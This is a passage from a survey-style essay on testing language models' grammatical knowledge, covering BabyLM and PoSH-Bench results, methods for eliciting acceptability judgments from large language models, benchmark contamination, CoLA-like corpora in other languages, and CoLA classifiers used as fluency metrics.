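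*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results. The best BLiMP scores are from GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. The 86% is higher than the 81.5% of GPT-2, which trained on about 80 times as much text, and close to the 88.6% that individual people score, but ten points below their majority vote.

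More recent results have not clearly improved on this. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner on 10 million words as a model that adjusts which words it hides as training proceeds. For the 2026 competition, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the leading scores on 6 May as 80.75% on the English BLiMP, 81.70% on a Dutch version and 78.60% on a Chinese one. The competition was still running then, so the final entries may have scored higher. The main tracks do not use CoLA. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists seven fine-tuning tasks, several of them from GLUE, but not CoLA.

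Bazin and colleagues doubt that the training conditions resemble a child's. Only about 19% of GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech, and 10% was speech involving children. Most entries also go through their text several times, up to ten since 2025, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Bazin and colleagues found that replacing written text with speech addressed to children made no consistent difference, and *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites the same finding for English, French and German. They argue that the kind of input should matter if networks learn as children do.

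BLiMP is also a poor test of Chomsky's argument, because most of its constructions are common in ordinary speech. Yang and colleagues therefore built PoSH-Bench from four constructions that linguists cite to support the argument. Besides islands and yes/no questions, it covers reflexives (*The boy said the girl likes herself*, not *himself*) and *wanna*, which is fine in *When do you wanna laugh?* but bad in *\*Who do you wanna laugh?* For the smaller training sets, they removed the sentences that would directly teach the rules. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

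| | Transformer, 10 million words | 5-gram, 10 million | Transformer, 100 million | 5-gram, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 58.3 | 81.5 | 63.9 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 60.7 | 51.9 | 57.5 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 45.3 | 73.1 | 43.4 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 77.4 | 92.1 | 73.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformer beat chance on all four with only 10 million words, and conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to these rules. The 5-gram results make this conclusion look too generous. A 5-gram model looks only four words back, so it can't represent the structure of a sentence, yet it did better than the transformer on yes/no questions and equally well on *wanna* at 10 million words. Beating chance on those two therefore required no rule about structure. The evidence that the transformer learned such rules is much stronger for islands, and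 for reflexives once it has more text.

The transformer got no better at yes/no questions, Chomsky's standard example, when its training text grew from 10 to 100 million words. GPT-5.4 gets more than 90% right in every part of PoSH-Bench, so a network can evidently learn the construction from far more text. Children's learning curves are steeper, although psychologists test children differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

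The researchers also tried to make grammar easier for the transformer to learn. They pretrained one version on an artificial language of nested brackets, pushed another to attend to words that are close in the grammatical tree, and initially restricted a third to recent words, as a young child's memory might. These changes improved performance on general tests of grammar, but none helped consistently across the four constructions.

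They also report that training on child-like text worked better than training on Wikipedia for reflexives, yes/no questions and *wanna*. This makes sense for *wanna*, which hardly appears in Wikipedia. But in their own table, the transformer scored higher on yes/no questions when trained on Wikipedia, at every size.

Bazin and colleagues think these results neither refute nor confirm the poverty of the stimulus argument, which is fair so far. A model's failure can't confirm it because a better general learner may come along. Success would count against it only if the learner's built-in biases were not a form of innate grammar. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) notes that with so little text a model's behaviour depends largely on the biases that come from its design and training method, and asks for independent reasons to think that people share them. This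 is a strong objection to a theory of how adults process sentences, but it matters less here. Chomsky argued that no learner without language-specific biases could succeed, and a transformer's biases are general enough that the same design also works on images.

### Whether agreement with people is competence

Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, argue that linguists designed their tests to investigate human competence, and that language models don't acquire language by the same mechanisms or have competence in the human sense. They would therefore object to calling a network competent even if it were trained on only as many words as a child hears and matched people on every construction. A model's performance shows little about how people do the same thing. They accept tests of performance as measures of what a model does, and CoLA scores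 can be used that way.

Across BLiMP's 67 sets, the neural models' strengths and weaknesses matched people's only moderately and one another's more closely. The correlation between the LSTM and Transformer-XL was 0.9. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues suggest that neural networks share some biases that people don't have, though the two models also trained on similar text.

One reply is that linguists can't observe a person's competence directly either, and infer it from the same kind of judgment. But they have much more evidence about people, who speak, understand and learn in similar ways, so the same judgments are weaker evidence about a network. A better reply accepts that a network may be as unlike a child as an aeroplane is unlike a bird. If someone had argued that flight requires flapping wings, the first aeroplane would have refuted them without explaining how birds fly. The poverty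 of the stimulus argument includes a similar claim, that a general learner couldn't find the rules of grammar from what children hear. A network could disprove that claim even if it learned nothing like a child. This wouldn't show that children lack innate grammar, since they might have it anyway.

Scott-Phillips (2025), in *Why Do Humans Have Linguistic Intuition?*, proposes that speakers have no special capacity for sensing what is grammatical, though most linguists assume they do. He argues that their judgments are a by-product of how people interpret communication. Listeners expect what they hear to be worth the effort of understanding it, and a sentence seems wrong when it can't meet that expectation. In his example, *I don't want to go to the cinema* is fine and *I don't want going to the cinema* is not, even though the meaning is clear.

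If he is right, CoLA's labels record the side effects of interpretation, and no score on them could measure a sense of grammaticality in people or machines. His proposal still has to explain why one of the cinema sentences fails the listener's expectation when the two seem to mean the same thing. The reason must be specific to English. It would be a convention about which form of the verb follows *want*, and a list of such conventions looks a lot like a grammar. The labels would still be regular enough for a network to learn, and matching them would still show that it had picked up the conventions of English. But people would reach their judgments by trying to understand a speaker, and a network that had only ever predicted text would have to reach them in some other way.

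## CoLA and large language models, 2022 to 2026

Before large language models, researchers usually had to train a classifier on labelled examples to get a network to judge a single CoLA sentence. A large language model has billions of weights and can often carry out a task from a written request, called a prompt. Many developers strengthen this ability with instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. A model that judges sentences without training on CoLA's labels can't have learned its grammar from them, which removes one of the main objections to the fine-tuned scores. However, the result now depends on how researchers obtain the judgment from the model.

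### Three ways to get a judgment

The obvious way to test a large language model on CoLA is to ask it whether each sentence is acceptable. One of the prompts in Hu and Levy's (2023) *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* asks whether the sentence that follows is a good sentence of English and requests a Yes or No answer. Researchers can also put a few labelled sentences before the question, much as Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers practised on 20 examples. The labelled sentences give the model an idea of what counts as acceptable without changing its weights.

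A one-word answer hides how close the decision was. Researchers who can see the model's output probabilities can instead compare the two possible answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.3 and No 0.1, the sentence scores 0.75. For a single sentence, the natural cut-off is 0.5. For a minimal pair, the sentence with the higher score counts as the acceptable one, even if both scores are above 0.5.

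The last method calculates the probability the model assigns to the sentence, as in BLiMP, without asking the model a question. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) put the sentence after the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and calculated the probability of the whole text. After that lead-in, an ungrammatical sentence should be less probable than it would be alone.

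Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its knowledge of grammar. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would know as much English as any other model but could not answer the question. Probability methods avoid this problem, but they need access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always give. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for this reason, and OpenAI restricted access to another of its models shortly before their paper was accepted.

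### Whether the methods agree

Hu and Levy compared prompting with measuring sentence probabilities on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 series and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For grammar they used 735 minimal pairs, such as *Every child has studied* and *\*Every child have studied*. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences was more accurate than any of their three prompts. The further a prompt was from next-word prediction, the less its results correlated with the probabilities. They conclude that a model's failure on a prompt is not good evidence that it lacks the grammatical knowledge.

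Part of the gap comes from the scoring. With probabilities, the model only had to rank the good sentence above the bad one. When the prompt contained a single sentence, the model had to answer Yes to the good one and No to the bad one, which is harder for people too. Prompts that contained both sentences are a fairer comparison. They raised accuracy for every model that did better than chance, but probabilities still gave higher accuracy.

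Results changed with newer models and better prompts. Ide and colleagues compared nine methods on eight models, six of which they tested in English. The table shows the percentage of BLiMP pairs that each of these six models got right with four of the methods. For methods that use a prompt or lead-in, the figures are averages over five wordings.

| Model | Sentence probability | Sentence after lead-in | Yes/No probabilities | Choosing A or B |
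|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 79.6 | 84.4 | 73.6 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 88.9 | 81.9 |
| Mixtral | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Mixtral, instruction-tuned | 82.3 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 82.5 |

In the two Llama-3 rows, instruction tuning lowered the accuracy of plain sentence probabilities by 2.5 points and raised that of the Yes/No method by more than 15. Tuning can hardly have taught the model that much English grammar, so it probably taught it to answer the question. Tuning doesn't always help, since Qwen2 did slightly worse after it.

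Combining the lead-in method with the Yes/No method raised Qwen2 to 1.6 points above the human figure of 88.6%. Ide and colleagues describe that figure as the majority vote of 20 crowdworkers, but it is the average for individual workers. The majority vote was 96.4%, about six points above the best combination. Whatever the method, every model also had trouble when the bad sentence only reordered the words of the good one.

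Models' probabilities also match people's judgments in finer detail. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) re-examined an experiment in which other researchers had asked models whether sentences were grammatically correct. It instead compared each sentence's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) with that of a minimally different sentence. The lower a sentence's surprisal relative to its partner's, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two GPT-3.5 models.

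Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether the answers of 21 open models reflect the models' own probabilities. Any two good models of English will agree about most sentences, so a match between a model's answers and its probabilities proves little. The researchers therefore checked whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. The answers did not, which suggests that they are based on a general knowledge of English and not on the model's own probabilities.

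### Scores on CoLA itself

All the figures above are for pairs of sentences, but CoLA presents sentences one at a time, so a model can't be tested on which of two it ranks higher. For single sentences, Hu and colleagues had found that no score based on probability separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences well. Two of their five scores measure how much more probable a sentence is under the model than if its words were drawn at random, either with equal probability from the whole vocabulary or according to their frequency. Both did worse than the two scores that divide by the sentence's length.

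Beauchemin and Khoury (2025), in *QFrCoLA*, tested open models with about 7 billion weights on CoLA's development sentences without any fine-tuning. These models' MCC ranged from about −0.04 to 0.15. BERT-base, which they fine-tuned on the training set, scored 0.639 in-domain and 0.544 out-of-domain. Beauchemin and Khoury conclude that the large models do not seem to have acquired linguistic judgment in pretraining.

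I would not read much into the low scores. Beauchemin and Khoury used Hugging Face's tool for zero-shot classification (classification without training examples). The tool is built for models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and models such as Mistral have not been trained as classifiers for that task. Mistral was right on 30.9% of the in-domain sentences, while rejecting every sentence would have scored 30.7%. On the Italian corpus, it scored 15.3%, while rejecting every sentence would have scored 14.6%. Mistral called nearly every sentence unacceptable in both languages, so the tests probably did not measure its knowledge of grammar.

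The table in the same paper also contains a mistake, since its Swedish figures for Mistral and Llama are identical to the Norwegian ones.

The ensemble of language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is better evidence of how well models can judge single sentences. Its majority vote agreed with 75% of CoLA's labels, while the average linguistics student agreed with 86%. On MELA, a 2024 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that covers ten languages, the commercial model GPT-4o outscored a fine-tuned XLM-R, while open models scored much lower.

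XLM-R is a modest baseline, however. Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues (2021), in *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*, fine-tuned its smaller version on English CoLA and got a mean MCC of 0.453.

Comparing scores across papers also requires checking which metric each one reports. Trotta and colleagues list 69.1 for one fine-tuned transformer and 69.2 for StructBERT as accuracies, and 86.4 for a later method that they describe as better. The first two are MCCs from GLUE. As accuracies, they would be no better than accepting every sentence. If a system wrongly accepts as many sentences as it wrongly rejects, an accuracy of 86.4% on CoLA corresponds to an MCC of about 0.68, so the three results are nearly equal. The same confusion could easily make a prompted model with 75% accuracy look better than a fine-tuned one with an MCC of 0.69.

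These scores don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. The open models that Beauchemin and Khoury tested date from 2022 to 2025 and are small by current standards. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in more than 90% of pairs in every part of PoSH-Bench, so current models very probably judge single sentences much better than the 2025 figures suggest, although a score on pairs can't be converted into an MCC on CoLA.

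### Why a good judge can score low

A prompted model has to set its own threshold for how odd a sentence must be to count as unacceptable. Suppose two judges each see 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences. One accepts 616 of the acceptable sentences and rejects 220 of the unacceptable ones, for an MCC of 0.61. The other is stricter, accepting only 350 of the acceptable sentences but rejecting 289 of the unacceptable ones, for an MCC of 0.44. Under signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, the two can be equally good at telling the sentences apart and differ only in their thresholds. Fine-tuning on CoLA's 8,551 training sentences fits a model's threshold to the corpus's labels.

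Linguists labeled about 83% of the in-domain sentences in the Japanese dataset *JCoLA* as acceptable. Individual crowdworkers agreed with the labels on only 76.0% of the sentences they judged, less than if they had accepted every sentence. The best fine-tuned model reached 86.4%. Native speakers presumably know Japanese at least as well as the model does, so much of its advantage must come from having learned how the linguists label sentences.

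The wording of the prompt may cause further disagreement. A model trained on a lot of writing advice may treat "grammatically correct" as including rules taught in school, and so might reject Ross's *I said that my father, he was tight as a hoot-owl*, which CoLA labels acceptable. Labelled examples in the prompt could correct this. Hu and Levy used none, but thought that examples might improve the results.

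A model that agreed with CoLA's labels as often as the average linguistics student does would score slightly below the largest T5. A gap that small would be weak evidence of how well the model knows English.

### Whether models have seen the answers

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training text. CoLA is highly vulnerable to contamination because its labelled training and development sentences have been on the web since 2018, and the source publications reveal the private test labels.

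Contamination should affect prompting and probability scoring differently. A model that has memorised the CoLA files could repeat the label when asked, which would raise its score. Probability scoring could become less accurate, because a model may assign a high probability to an unacceptable sentence that textbooks often reprint. Hu and colleagues make a related point about *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which was improbable when Chomsky coined it but is now one of the best-known sentences in linguistics.

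Hu and Levy guarded against this in part of their study. One of their word-prediction tests used sentences that had been public since 2018, so they wrote 222 new items from news articles published in March 2023, after the models' training data ended. But their grammar pairs came from benchmarks that were already public by 2020.

Researchers could test whether a model has memorised CoLA's public development sentences by comparing its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the hidden test set, or on new sentences that linguists write on the same patterns. A clear drop would suggest memorisation. The hidden test set is the weaker comparison, because the model may also have read the books its sentences come from. Until such comparisons are made, a high score from a prompted model is harder to interpret than a low one, because contamination is unlikely to have caused a low score.

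### Corpora in other languages

The English results could be specific to English, or to the 23 publications that CoLA draws on. Researchers have built similar corpora in several other languages, and the table compares four of them with CoLA.

| Language | Where the sentences come from | Sentences | Acceptable | A fine-tuned result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23 linguistics publications | 10,657 | 70.5% | MCC 0.639 in-domain, 0.544 out-of-domain (development sets) |
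| Italian | 12 linguistics publications | 9,722 | 84.5% | MCC 0.603 in-domain |
| Japanese | Textbooks, handbooks and journal articles | 10,020 | 82.0% | MCC 0.461 in-domain, 0.507 out-of-domain |
| Quebec French | A Quebec government language guide | 25,153 | 69.5% | Accuracy 82.9% |
| Nepali | CoLA in translation | about 9,750 | about 70% | Accuracy 88.3% |

Trotta and colleagues copied most of the Italian examples by hand because few of the books were available in digital form. They followed CoLA's rules closely and also left out Italian translations of foreign examples, since a sentence's acceptability may change in translation. An Italian BERT had a mean MCC of 0.603 and an LSTM had 0.278, similar to the 0.582 and 0.320 that Warstadt and Bowman found in English.

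The Italian BERT's score fell to 0.198 on out-of-domain sentences, which came from psycholinguistic experiments where people rated sentences from 1 to 7. Trotta and colleagues counted an average rating of 3.5 or more as acceptable, although the scale's midpoint is 4. The sentences were also longer and covered other constructions. Even so, the model matched linguists' labels well but ordinary speakers' ratings badly, as one would expect if part of its skill came from learning the linguists' habits.

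Their other experiment tested what a model learns from fine-tuning. XLM-R, which was pretrained on text in both English and Italian, had an MCC of 0.114 on Italian after fine-tuning on English alone, against 0.440 after fine-tuning on Italian. Transfer from Italian to English was equally poor. If the model had learned only what "acceptable" means, its training in one language should have prepared it to judge the other. It apparently also learned a good deal that is specific to each language, such as which verbs allow which patterns. Fine-tuning on both languages together raised the scores to 0.517 for Italian and 0.508 for English.

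The main contribution of *JCoLA*, a Japanese corpus, is that it separates easy sentences from hard ones. It takes 8,649 sentences from textbooks and handbooks for training and in-domain testing, and 1,371 from articles in a specialist journal for out-of-domain testing. The best model had an in-domain MCC of 0.461, compared with 0.384 for individual crowdworkers and 0.437 for their majority vote. On the journal sentences, which the compilers had filtered in a way that favoured people, it scored 0.507 and individual crowdworkers scored 0.653.

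Models scored highest on simple sentences in Japanese, as they had in English. On the journal sentences, the average MCC was 0.599 for simple sentences and 0.248 for the other constructions. In Italian, models did not score highest on simple sentences, partly because most of these also contained another construction that the researchers had marked. The ranking of constructions by difficulty therefore seems to depend on the corpus and on how its compilers annotate it.

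The Quebec French corpus tests official usage norms, so results on it aren't evidence about the grammar in speakers' heads. Beauchemin and Khoury took its sentences from the advice articles of the province's language office, which mark recommended usage in green and errors in red. The articles mark *rencontrer les besoins*, modelled on the English *meet the needs*, as wrong, though many Quebecers presumably say it. Another rejected sentence has an old man who *s'est levé debout* ("stood up upright"), which is merely redundant. CoLA leaves out rules of this kind. A fine-tuned French model reached 82.9% accuracy, so a network can learn official norms from labels about as well as it learns linguists' judgments.

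Nyachhyon, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidating and Developing Benchmarking Datasets for the Nepali Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, translated CoLA itself, which the Italian compilers had avoided doing. They used GPT-4o-mini and corrected inaccurate translations by hand. A sentence that breaks a rule of English need not break any rule of Nepali, and a translation program may well correct the error. XLM-R classified 85.6% of the Nepali sentences correctly, but only 81% of the English development sentences in Trotta and colleagues' experiment. The test sets differ, but it is odd for a translation to be easier than the original. One possible reason is that bad English produces awkward Nepali, which a classifier can detect without knowing the rule the linguist was illustrating.

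A difference in score between two languages means little when two groups get very different results from the same corpus. Beauchemin and Khoury ran the same kinds of model on eight languages, which should make the languages easier to compare, but their Italian BERT scored 0.446 on the test set, and their Japanese BERT scored 0.067 on the out-of-domain sentences, where *JCoLA* reports 0.247 for a BERT of the same size. The finding that holds up best across these corpora is that transformers fine-tuned on the language in question do far better than chance on linguists' labels.

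### CoLA classifiers as judges of fluency

*RoMe* (Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier trained on CoLA as part of a metric for evaluating generated sentences. A small neural network computes a single score from three measurements: how close the generated sentence's meaning is to that of a reference sentence, how much the two differ in grammatical structure, and the probability of "acceptable" from a BERT model fine-tuned on CoLA.

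The classifier handles gross errors well. It gave a score of 0.94 to *Munich is situated in the south of Germany* and 0.17 to a string that repeats *elon* and *tesla* several times. But adding it to the metric raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.691 to 0.701 on 100 sentences from dialogue systems, and a gain that small could be due to chance in such a small sample. On sentences that the researchers had deliberately altered, the full metric's correlation with human ratings of grammar was between 0.14 and 0.28, which was weak but higher than for the four rival metrics.

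CoLA's definition of acceptability explains some of the difficulty. The corpus has no sentences that are bad only in context, so a classifier is not trained to penalize a sentence for contradicting the previous one. A classifier that had learned the labels perfectly would accept *The horse raced past the barn fell*, which is not fluent, and reject *Usually, any lion is majestic*, which many readers would accept.

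The classifier's probability is also easy to misread as a degree of fluency. The classifier was trained on yes-or-no labels, so 0.94 means fairly high confidence that a linguist would mark the sentence acceptable. A sentence that scores 0.80 is a less certain case but may read just as well. Rony and colleagues report 80.6% accuracy on out-of-domain sentences, where accepting every sentence would score about 69%. Roughly one verdict in five is therefore wrong even before the classifier is applied to machine-written text.
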